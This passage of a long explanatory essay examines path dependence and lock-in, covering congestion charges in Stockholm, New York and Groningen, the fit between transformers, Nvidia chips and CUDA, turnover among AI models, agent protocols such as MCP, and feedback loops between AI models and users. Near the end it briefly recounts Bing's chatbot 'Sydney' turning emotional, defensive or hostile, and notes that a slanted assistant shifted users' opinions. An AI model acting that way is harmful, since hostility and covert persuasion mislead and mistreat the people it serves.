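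Some suburbs held their own referendums, and if all the votes are added together, a majority opposed the charge. Only municipalities where polls already showed opposition held these votes, so the total is weak evidence of opinion in the region as a whole. The suburban referendums also had no legal force, because the charging zone lay entirely within the city of Stockholm.

### New York's charge and the attempts to stop it

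About 90% of trips into the busiest part of Manhattan are not by car, according to Streetsblog NYC's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong* (2026). New York State approved a toll there mainly to raise money for the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the subway and buses. The toll was due to start in June 2024, but a few weeks earlier Governor Kathy Hochul paused it indefinitely, citing the cost of living. WTOP News' *New York’s congestion toll into Manhattan upheld by a federal judge* (2026) reports that many people thought she wanted to protect Democrats in suburban congressional races. After the election she revived the toll but cut it from $15 to $9.

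New York City's congestion charge began on 5 January 2025. Most drivers pay $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day and $2.25 at night. Passengers in taxis and app-based cars pay a smaller charge per trip.

In February 2025 the Trump administration withdrew federal approval for the toll, gave New York a month to end it and threatened to withhold other federal money. New York kept the cameras on and sued. Judge Lewis Liman temporarily blocked the federal action in May and ruled it unlawful in March 2026. He found that the agreement with the federal government left the decision to end the toll to New York, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). But he did not permanently bar the government from trying another route, according to Land Line's *Court shuts down Trump’s bid to end NYC congestion pricing* (2026). The government appealed against his ruling in June, and its lawyers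 argue that an agency must be free to change its priorities, according to Yemi's *Trump DOJ scrambles for new excuse after judge’s 'breathtaking' rebuke*. In July a federal appeals court rejected a separate challenge by two suburban counties, according to Uebelacker's *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll* (2026).

### What New York's toll has achieved so far

The MTA estimates that the toll reduced the number of vehicles entering the zone in 2025 by 27 million, or 11%. Its cameras count the vehicles that enter, but the number expected without the toll is estimated from earlier years. The trend since then is easier to check because the same cameras counted vehicles in both years. SparkyData calculates in *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% lower than a year earlier. Entries by cars, pickups and vans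 fell by 7%, while those by taxis and app-based cars, which make up more than a third of the weekday total, rose by 2%. These figures show no sign yet that drivers are returning as they get used to paying.

Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, estimates a much larger fall in hourly traffic, 40 to 45%, by comparing streets in the zone with Manhattan streets north of it. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the MTA's count. If the toll pushed some drivers onto the northern streets, the comparison would count them twice, once as a loss inside the zone and once as a gain outside it.

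The evidence on speed is mixed. State officials report that vehicles in the zone moved 4% faster in 2025 than in 2024, while a working paper based on Google Maps data estimates that they moved about 11% faster than they would have without the toll. Both figures can be right if traffic would otherwise have slowed by about 6%. Yet the city's measure of yellow taxi speeds has dropped to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest on record. SparkyData notes that the number of vehicles entering the zone has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, but taxis still slowed in the 2010s. Congestion also depends on how far vehicles drive inside the zone and how much road space they have.

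Bus speeds in the zone rose by 2.3% according to state figures reported in amNewYork's *Congestion pricing*, and by 5% according to a study by Hunter College and the Regional Plan Association, a planning group that supports the toll. The subway carried about 7% more trips in 2025 than in 2024, but ridership was still only about 85% of its pre-pandemic level. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) points out that the toll's effect has to be separated from the recovery already under way.

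Claims about air quality look weaker. Officials have often cited a Cornell study that found 22% less particulate pollution in the first six months of congestion pricing. In August 2026, a city report found almost no statistically significant changes after a full year (Spangler, 2026, *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air*). The city's result is easier to believe because much of Manhattan's particulate matter comes from buildings or blows in from elsewhere, so an 11% fall in vehicles could hardly have cut it by 22%.

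The toll raised $562 million in its first year, according to Transport Topics' *Federal Judge Backs MTA in New York Congestion Toll Case*, and the MTA expects it to finance $15 billion of improvements, mostly by borrowing against future tolls. That borrowing also makes the toll harder to abolish, much as the Highway Trust Fund protected road building. Once the MTA has sold bonds and signed contracts for new signals and elevators, anyone who ends the toll has to find the money elsewhere. The Bond Buyer quotes Liman's remark that few people would buy such bonds if any transportation secretary could cancel the revenue.

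### What changed and what stayed

| City | Main change | Measured fall in traffic | Left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groningen | Road space | 44–47% within the inner city | The ring road and driving outside the centre |
| Stockholm | Price | about 22% across the boundary | A free bypass, with another planned |
| New York | Price | 11% entering the zone | Most of the street layout, and heavy taxi traffic |

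The percentages measure different things, so they don't show that Groningen's method was twice as effective as Stockholm's. Groningen blocked some of the old routes, while a charge still lets people drive if they value the trip enough to pay. Charges also raise money, but they reduce traffic only while the authorities keep collecting them. If New York stopped charging, most of the traffic would probably return, as it did in Stockholm.

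In the terms of Arthur's model, the three cities changed the payoffs of particular trips without rebuilding their suburbs or requiring anyone to sell a car. Most people who stopped driving into the centre could still drive everywhere else.

### The objection from the suburbs

Metz argues that public transport, walking and cycling are generally attractive alternatives to driving only in dense city centres, where there is little room for cars. Elsewhere, he says, the car appeals because its speed lets people reach more places. In a suburb with few jobs nearby, having a car may determine whether a person can take a job at all. Lower fares alone may not persuade people to drive less. When the German state of Hesse gave a group of its employees free public transport, their car use did not decline.

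The results from Stockholm support much of this objection. Driving in the inner city fell by about 16% and traffic on roads outside it by just over 5%, so the charge did affect the suburbs. But carbon dioxide emissions from traffic in the whole county fell by only 2 to 3%. Suppose a suburban household makes 20 car trips a week, three of them into the centre. If the charge cuts those three trips by a fifth and leaves the other 17 unchanged, the household's total number of car trips falls by 3%.

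Whole cities have done better over longer periods. Metz cites a study by Buehler and colleagues of five large cities in Austria, Germany and Switzerland over about 25 years. The car's share of trips fell from 40% to 27% in Vienna, from 39% to 30% in Zurich, and by five to seven percentage points in Berlin, Hamburg and Munich. Buehler and colleagues credit combinations of policies that made driving slower, less convenient and more expensive. The figures cover outer districts as well as the old centres, but not commuter towns beyond the city limits. Even the outer districts are usually denser and better served by trains than American suburbs.

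The Dutch town of Houten, near Utrecht, shows that a suburb can be built to depend less on cars. Planners laid it out from the 1970s with direct cycle paths to the centre and a ring road that drivers must use to travel between neighbourhoods, much as in Groningen. About 50,000 people live there, many in family houses with gardens. But Houten had this layout from the beginning, so it does not show how to convert a suburb that already has wide roads and cul-de-sacs.

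There is little good evidence that existing low-density suburbs have become less dependent on cars. *Why Multimodal Reform Falters in Car-Centric Cities* (Iravani, 2026) argues that reforms there tend to bring local improvements without changing the wider metropolitan area. The paper is mainly conceptual, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but Tysons fits the description. Ending parking minimums and adding footpaths between dead-end streets would help, but most of the benefit would come as owners rebuild over several decades.

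### What made reversal possible

All three cities had kept an alternative to the car that worked without further coordination. A driver in Stockholm could take the metro the next morning even if nobody else did. Lock-in is much stronger in a suburb without a usable bus, because one person giving up driving does not create a bus service. The loss of a streetcar line or a compact neighbourhood therefore matters beyond its current passengers and residents, because it removes an option that a later government might need.

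Each city also had an authority that could act despite strong opposition. Groningen's left-wing parties had a council majority, Sweden's Greens held the balance of power, and New York had a state law and an agreement that a judge was willing to enforce. Suburban opponents could delay or scale back these policies, as they may have done in New York, but they could not easily veto them.

A trial seems to have decided the vote on Stockholm's congestion charge, which voters would probably have rejected a year earlier. The trial worked because the charge was easy to switch on and off and its benefits appeared within weeks. A new rail line or a denser suburb would take years to build before anyone could try it. Groningen and New York went ahead without a trial, and public acceptance came later in Groningen and is still only moderate in New York.

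A crisis was the least necessary of these conditions. Road deaths and the oil embargo made Dutch voters more willing to question their reliance on cars, but Stockholm's charge came from a coalition deal, after congestion had been bad for years. The United States went through the same oil crisis, but it responded with smaller cars and a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and most of its commuters kept driving.

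## Chips, software and data centers for AI

Nearly all of today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs that learn from examples, and use or build on a design called the transformer. Most run on Nvidia's graphics chips and rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them. A better combination of model design, chips and software may exist. If it does, developers might be able to switch to it fairly easily, or they might find the present one as hard to leave as the gasoline engine or a railway gauge.

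### How the parts came to fit one another

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and multiplies it by a table of other numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. If a layer turns three numbers into two, each result is the sum of three products, so the layer needs six multiplications. If it turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096, it needs nearly 17 million. These multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip that can do thousands at once has a large advantage.

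Ordinary processors work through varied instructions a few at a time. Engineers developed graphics chips, or GPUs, for video games and films, which require the same simple calculation for every point in an image. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 to let programmers use its graphics chips for other work. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

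Earlier networks for language read a text word by word, so the calculation for the 500th word had to wait for the 499th. During training, a transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, mostly by multiplying tables of numbers. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, presented being easier to run in parallel as one of the design's main advantages. That same year, Nvidia began adding circuits designed for this kind of multiplication to its chips.

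The fit between chips and neural networks was accidental at first and later became deliberate, although some of it was still accidental. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not design its A100 chip for the image generators that later ran on it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the resulting feedback, in which a design that trains efficiently on available chips attracts larger experiments, better tools and more investment, until its dominance looks inevitable.

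### The hardware lottery

In Hooker's terms, an idea wins the *hardware lottery* when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the long neglect of neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until the 2010s. Most of the special computers built for AI in the meantime favored LISP and Prolog, languages suited to the logic-based AI of the time. Later chips for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for their development. Gamers eventually paid for the development of the chips that neural networks needed, much as phone buyers paid for the development of the batteries later used in electric cars.

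Neural networks also lacked the large collections of labelled images that the internet later made possible, so hardware probably explains only part of the delay. They eventually became the dominant approach, so this is a case of path dependence rather than lock-in.

Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognize objects from different angles. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Suppose a new design needs 30% fewer calculations than a transformer, but existing chips perform them at a quarter of the speed. Training it would take 0.7 / 0.25 = 2.8 times as long, so a researcher with a fixed budget would probably give up on it. A custom chip might solve the problem, but by Hooker's figures it would take two or three years and $30–80 million to develop. Chipmakers need a use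 that will last more than three years, and nobody can be sure that an untested design will be used for that long.

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell how an idea would have done on different hardware. Liebowitz and Margolis made the same objection to claims about abandoned technologies in general. It is also possible that developers stay with transformers because transformers keep getting better. Hooker doubted in 2020 that making networks ever larger would keep improving results. Yet the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests of AI models, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to the research organization Epoch AI.

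*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that hardware may be holding back text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage and refine it in several rounds instead of writing one word after another. This now looks like a weak example of lock-in, because Google and a startup called Inception both introduced such models in 2025, and Inception's ran very fast on ordinary Nvidia chips. Text diffusion models also usually contain a transformer.

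Mamba is a better example of how hardware influences design. A transformer has to make four times as many comparisons between words when a text is twice as long. Mamba, a rival design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, avoids this by keeping a running summary of what it has read. But they had to adapt it to existing chips, and the next year they reworked it to rely more on multiplying tables of numbers, which made its central part two to eight times faster on those chips. Several companies, including Alibaba and Nvidia itself, have since released models that mix layers of this general kind with transformer layers.

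### What it takes to leave CUDA

Most AI researchers seldom write CUDA code. They use toolkits such as PyTorch, which in principle can run on several kinds of chip. But these toolkits rely on thousands of small programs called kernels, each of which makes one operation run fast on a particular chip. A researcher who moves to another chip may find some kernels slow and others missing. *HetGPU* (2025) explains that a company with both Nvidia and AMD chips can't simply move a job from one to the other when a chip fails. Its programmers must either keep two versions of the code or use a translation tool and fix its errors.

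*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls software the largest practical barrier to chips other than GPUs. Rival chips are held back more by immature software than by a lack of computing power. This is an example of technical interrelatedness, and programmers' training strengthens it. Programmers learn CUDA because employers use it, which gives employers a reason to keep using it, much as typists and offices kept each other on QWERTY.

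Switching to a new chip makes more financial sense for large buyers than for small ones. Suppose it costs $50 million to write and test software for a new chip that is 20% cheaper to use. A company that spends $10 billion on chips would save $2 billion, while a university group that spends $1 million would save $200,000, far less than the cost of the software. The largest AI companies have moved a lot of their work to other chips. Google trained its Gemini 3 model on its own TPUs. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and in October 2025 it announced a deal for up to a million TPUs. That same month, OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD chips to use six gigawatts of power.

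Google can afford to develop software for TPUs because it profits from their success, so it is the kind of sponsor that Liebowitz and Margolis expect to rescue a good alternative. Smaller users have to cooperate. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) says that researchers who simulate atoms and molecules have more bargaining power than they use. It recommends that they agree on a short list of operations they all need and approach chipmakers together. The researchers are also developing shared software libraries that work on different chips.

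Some rival chips are easier to use than others. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compared eight platforms and found that, apart from traditional graphics chips, TPUs and Intel's Gaudi had the most mature software. In China, US export controls have given companies a strong reason to accept the cost of switching, and Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads offer alternatives to CUDA.

AI itself may make it easier to leave CUDA. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes an AI model trained to write kernels both for CUDA and for Moore Threads' chips. If such models become reliable, a company could switch without retraining its programmers, an option that offices with QWERTY typists never had. But coding models generally have far more CUDA code to learn from, so for some time they may write better code for Nvidia's chips than for others.

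Google's TPUs, like Nvidia's chips, are designed to multiply large tables of numbers, so switching from Nvidia to Google doesn't change the approach. Capsule networks ran badly on both kinds of chip. Chips that work very differently, such as those modelled on the brain's nerve cells, have much less software and no large group of users to pay for more.

Most of Nvidia's rivals depend on the same factories as Nvidia. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025) point out in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that can print the finest chip features. Each machine costs several hundred million dollars. TSMC in Taiwan, the leading user of these machines, makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. A customer that switches from Nvidia to one of these other companies can therefore remain just as dependent on TSMC.

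### How long each layer lasts

The parts of an AI system wear out or go out of date at very different speeds.

| Layer | How long it lasts | What switching takes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weeks at the top, perhaps a year or two in use | New instructions and tests |
| Programming interface | Several years | Small changes to code |
| Agent protocol | Unknown, as the main ones date from 2024 and 2025 | Adapters, or changes by both sides |
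| Chip | About three to six years | New equipment and tuned software |
| Chip software | Nearly 20 years so far for CUDA | Rewritten kernels and retrained staff |
| Data center building | Decades | A new site, permits and construction |
| Power supply | Contracts of up to 20 years, plants for longer | New plants or grid connections |

Many developers have copied the format of OpenAI's programming interface, the set of commands through which other programs use its models. A customer can therefore sometimes try a rival's model by changing little more than a web address and a model name. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that this makes dependence on AI providers generally less binding than dependence on a conventional business application, which may hold a company's data and working methods. This is reasonable for simple uses, but a company that has spent months testing a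 model on medical records has to repeat much of that work if it switches.

In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects new path dependencies as AI systems take over more of software development, because whoever controls those systems gains influence over how all other software is made. Portable code wouldn't help much if no one at a company could still maintain it without a particular AI tool. This is still a forecast, and the ease of switching models is evidence against it.

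The layers that last longest are the least specific to today's AI. An electricity connection can supply any kind of computer, and a data center can house chips of a new design, perhaps after changes to its cooling. Kernels and chips are tailored much more closely to the current approach, but companies replace chips every few years. In car-dependent suburbs, by contrast, the street layout lasts longest and is also one of the features that most encourage driving.

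The durable layers can still lock in energy sources. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner is reopening for the purpose. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, quote an oil and gas expert who says that some data centers want their own gas connections and could become major customers for fossil fuels. That is one person's observation, but a gas plant built for a data center could easily outlast several generations of chips and models. It would then keep emitting greenhouse gases even if AI developers had switched to a completely different approach.

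### Spending and old chips

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures that Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that such spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The totals include some equipment unrelated to AI.

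How much of this money is sunk depends on how long the chips remain useful, which people dispute. In their accounts for 2025, Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of most servers over as long as six years, and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the period from six years to five for some of its equipment, citing the pace of AI development. Some investors think two or three years is more realistic, since Nvidia now aims to release a new generation of chips every year. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year if it lasts six years and $10,000 if it lasts three.

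An outdated chip can still be worth running. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that Nvidia's toughest competitor is its own earlier generation, Hopper, because customers have already paid for millions of those chips. Suppose a Hopper chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity then costs about 11 cents an hour, while *Photons = Tokens* gives rental prices of $2 to $3.50 an hour. Even if rents fell by three-quarters, the chip's owner, like the owner of the old boiler, would do better to keep it running than to switch it off.

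This reasoning fails where electricity is scarce. If a data center already uses all the power it can get, each old chip takes up power that a new one could use. Suppose new chips do three times as much work with the same electricity. Its owner might then scrap chips that still work, because replacing them all could triple the data center's output without waiting years for a larger grid connection.

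Sunk cost is therefore a fairly weak form of lock-in, and rapid growth makes it weaker. A company that nearly doubles its spending in a year can try different chips in its new buildings without giving up any old ones. Sunk cost would matter more if growth stopped. Companies would then have a huge stock of paid-for chips and little new money, so a model design that needed different hardware would have to compete with designs that could use the existing chips almost for free.

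### Turnover among models

GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models that took the lead through June 2026. Epoch AI found that these models typically kept the lead for about seven weeks.

The count slightly overstates the turnover because it includes leads too small to be statistically meaningful and treats a company overtaking its own model as a change. OpenAI made five of the six models with the longest leads. Every model that has led since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average.

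Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers another way to avoid lock-in, because no supplier can withdraw them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the leading closed models since January. It counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model's lead was within the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months.

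The true gap is probably larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference may be because testers used outside companies that ran the open models at lower quality. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Even eight months is short compared with the life of a chip.

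None of this shows that developers could easily leave the approach the models share. Carmakers brought out new models every year for most of the twentieth century, and nearly all had gasoline engines. Buyers could switch from Ford to Chevrolet in a day because both used the same fuel, roads and repair skills. Customers can switch AI models easily for a similar reason. In Arthur's terms, the technology gaining adopters is the combination of transformers, parallel chips and their software, so every company's customers add to the same total.

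Competition may even strengthen the shared approach. A company that expects to lose its lead in seven weeks has more reason to make a reliable improvement to what it has than to spend three years on a new kind of chip. When it publishes a faster kernel or a better training method, its rivals can use that too, so an alternative design has to beat all the improvements combined. Schön and colleagues add that the dominant approach influences university courses and research priorities, so fewer people learn to develop anything else.

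Researchers can help break this lock-in because they also influence what chipmakers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would give chipmakers a market to aim for. Writing such algorithms costs less than building a chip for an untried method, but someone still has to fund research on methods that perform badly today.

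The approach as a whole looks strongly path dependent. Whether it is locked in is uncertain, because no clearly better alternative has yet appeared and failed to spread. The evidence from Mamba suggests that developers will adopt a new idea quickly if it runs on existing chips. An idea that needed new chips, new software and newly trained staff all at once would be a much harder test of whether they would switch.

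### Protocols for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, for example by searching a calendar, booking a flight and sending an email. It has to communicate with all these services. If 10 agents each need a separate connection to 50 services, developers have to build 500 connections. With a shared protocol, each agent and each service needs only one, or 60 in all. The protocol also has a network effect, because each agent that adopts it gives services more reason to adopt it, and vice versa.

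Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, for this purpose in November 2024. Its rival OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft soon supported it too. By the end of that year, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public services that used MCP. Google introduced a separate protocol, Agent2Agent, in April 2025 for communication between agents, and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. IBM's competing protocol later merged into Google's.

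In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a new fund that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the Linux Foundation. Paying members oversee the fund's budget and decide which projects it accepts, but they don't write the protocol. Anyone can propose a change in public, and a group of maintainers decides whether to accept it. Under rules adopted in 2025, a few lead maintainers can veto a decision. Anthropic no longer owns the protocol, but the people who know it best still have considerable power over it.

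The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has been easy to change so far. A revision in March 2025 let programs send several requests in one batch, and the next revision, in June, removed the feature. When two programs connect, they agree on a version that both support, so old and new versions can work side by side. Railways had no such option, since most trains fit only one track width. Programmers can also write adapters between protocols with little work, and AI can help them.

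Security is harder to correct later. The protocol's first version had no standard way for a service to check what an agent was allowed to do. The maintainers added one in March 2025 and revised it in June, but they can't make thousands of independent services install an update. An assistant that refuses to connect to outdated services is less useful than one that accepts them, so each developer has a reason to keep supporting the weaker version. The maintainers could set a date after which all the major assistants would refuse these connections, much as the southern railways agreed on two days in 1886 to change their gauge. This is still feasible because there are only a few large AI companies, but it will become harder as banks, hospitals and governments build their own systems on the protocol.

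## Feedback between AI models and the people who use them

AI may also change what people believe and what they know how to do, and such changes could be harder to reverse than a choice of protocol. Companies train language models on text that people wrote. People pick up ideas and wording from the models, and later models learn from what those people write.

In 2024, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found signs that people pick up language from AI models. In transcripts of about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube, speakers used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives an example of the whole feedback loop. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became emotional, defensive or hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended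 up in training data. A few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1, behave the same way. Companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this, so they can interrupt the loop when they notice what it is spreading.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the feedback loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs. It uses "lock-in" to mean that a belief has become irreversible, which is a stricter standard than the one applied to keyboards or railway gauges.

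The argument starts from a mathematical model. Suppose 100 people and one AI are estimating how often a drug causes headaches. In each round, everyone makes a new, imprecise measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate. The AI then combines all their estimates and announces the result. People treat that result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own measurements, so they count the same evidence twice.

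Everyone discounts what they hear. The AI gives weight *a* to each person's confidence, and each person gives weight *b* to the AI's. If the AI becomes one unit more confident, each of the 100 people becomes *b* units more confident, which together raises the AI's confidence by another 100*ab* units. When 100*ab* is less than 1, these increases shrink with each round, and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. When it is more than 1, the increases grow, and confidence rises so fast that new measurements hardly count and errors in the early ones become permanent.

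With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations on each side of the threshold. Beliefs converged on the truth when the product was 0.9, but every run settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

The proof doesn't show how far from the truth that value will be. The average of 100 independent measurements is usually close to the truth, so the group might end up only slightly wrong. The error would be more serious if most people began with the same mistake, which they would normally correct as evidence came in. The weights may also fall as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. People also check facts, and models can learn from sources other than their users' opinions.

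Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, another copy playing an expert read all 100 opinions and published a summary, and the 100 then revised their views. On all four questions, opinions converged near one extreme. On one question, the copies started divided, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds they had gathered around 0.9. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the expert, the copies received no new evidence, and people might defer much less.

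### Evidence from real conversations

The same study looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues used AI to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree. Baptism might be close to communion in this tree but far from tariffs. They measured diversity by how far apart two concepts picked at random from users' messages tended to be. The main tests covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

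Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The data better supported a more specific prediction: if new versions of a model absorb users' ideas and feed them back, the trend in diversity should turn downwards when a new version replaces an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three updates for which there were data. On one of the alternative measures, the trend turned the opposite way at one update.

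Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for the date, language and other differences. All six measures of diversity were lower after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure narrowly missed significance. For those two, each update was associated with a fall of about a ninth of the ordinary variation between observations, which is a small effect even if the updates caused it.

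The data show which topics people discussed but not what they believed about them, so a user who defends the death penalty and one who attacks it would count as having the same concept. An update also changes what a model does well, so people may bring it different tasks. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the training data cutoff for every GPT-3.5 version in the study, so users' newer ideas could have entered the models only through later fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and want randomized experiments. A year of conversations can't show whether any loss of diversity is irreversible, so the data are at most evidence of path dependence.

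### Whether AI makes people's work more alike

Experiments give clearer evidence that AI can narrow what a group produces. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people to explain why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. One person suggested that the world is an illusion and its artist is erasing the stars. Another suggested that aliens are draining the stars' energy. The AI's sample answers all involved dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

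The study collected 50 answers to each of eight tasks for each way of dividing the work between people and AI. AI help generally improved the quality of the answers but made them less diverse than those people wrote alone. The loss of diversity was largest when people copied the AI's answer, and smaller when they edited an AI draft or had the AI edit theirs. Using a mixture of models and letting people develop ideas with the AI in smaller steps also reduced the loss.

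The effect also depends on how many people use AI. If a share *x* of a group does, the average difference between two answers is

(1 − *x*)²*H* + *x*²*A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*M*

Here *H* is the average difference between two unaided answers, *A* between two AI-assisted ones, and *M* between one of each. Suppose *H* is 0.6, *A* is 0.4 and *M* is 0.7. Diversity is then 0.6 when nobody uses AI, still 0.6 when half the group does, and 0.4 when everyone does. At first, AI users add variety because their answers differ from everyone else's. Nguyen and colleagues mostly found that diversity declined as use grew, but under the formula, a profession where only some people use AI could look as varied as before and still lose diversity as more of them adopt it.

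Some of the largest estimates of narrowing come from comparing people's work with work AI produced alone. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev found that essays by people added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as essays by GPT-4. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) argues that most such studies leave out people who write with AI's help. But narrowing can also be severe when people work with AI. In a toy-design task described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), only 6% of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it.

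*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two experiments, one in which 200 people wrote short stories and another in which 400 people wrote advertisements for a camera. Half of each group had an AI assistant. Jo and Raghavan rewarded half the participants for originality and half for technical quality. Most people with the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar to one another, but people revised them so much that the final texts were nearly as varied as those written without the assistant, though still less varied on most measures.

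Rewarding originality made the AI users' advertisements more varied. The difference for stories was similar but not statistically significant. People with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and wrote texts that were more alike, so practice alone may not make their writing more varied.

Whether AI narrows the range of people's ideas seems to depend most on who supplies them. In an experiment on metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas narrowed the range, while using AI to polish people's own ideas did not. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people's ideas differed from one another more after they had worked with an AI that asked them questions than before. A company could make its assistant work this way with a software update, so this kind of narrowing is far from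 locked in.

The evidence on published writing and research is less direct. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, who found that AI made wording simpler and more uniform but left the core content the same. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million scientific papers and found that research using AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics. Most of that research used older kinds of machine learning, which work best where data are plentiful, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) examines AI systems that carry out whole studies themselves and describes their methods as diverse.

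AI models can also shift their users' opinions. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The writers moved towards that side in both their text and a survey afterwards. If millions of people used the same slanted assistant, their opinions would probably become more alike. But convergence can also bring people closer to the truth. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

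### Loss of skill as a switching cost

People who stop practising a skill may find it hard to give up the tool that replaced it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after it, the clinics used AI on some days and not on others, and the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

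If loss of skill caused the whole difference, a clinic that gave up AI would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients out of every 1,000 until its doctors recovered. But the study was observational, and other things changed too. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been busier or the patients different. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, which suggests that loss of skill was not the only cause. All 19 doctors were experienced, and three months is a short time to forget a skill, so they may only have become less attentive, which would be much easier to reverse. The study did not test how quickly they would improve after giving up AI.

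*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) adapts Arthur's equation to explain why people might keep delegating work to AI even as the results get worse. A person's payoff is the quality of the work divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus for every other person who works the same way. The bonus might come from shared tools or keeping up with colleagues' pace. Quality falls once delegation becomes common, because errors spread and people lose the ability to catch them.

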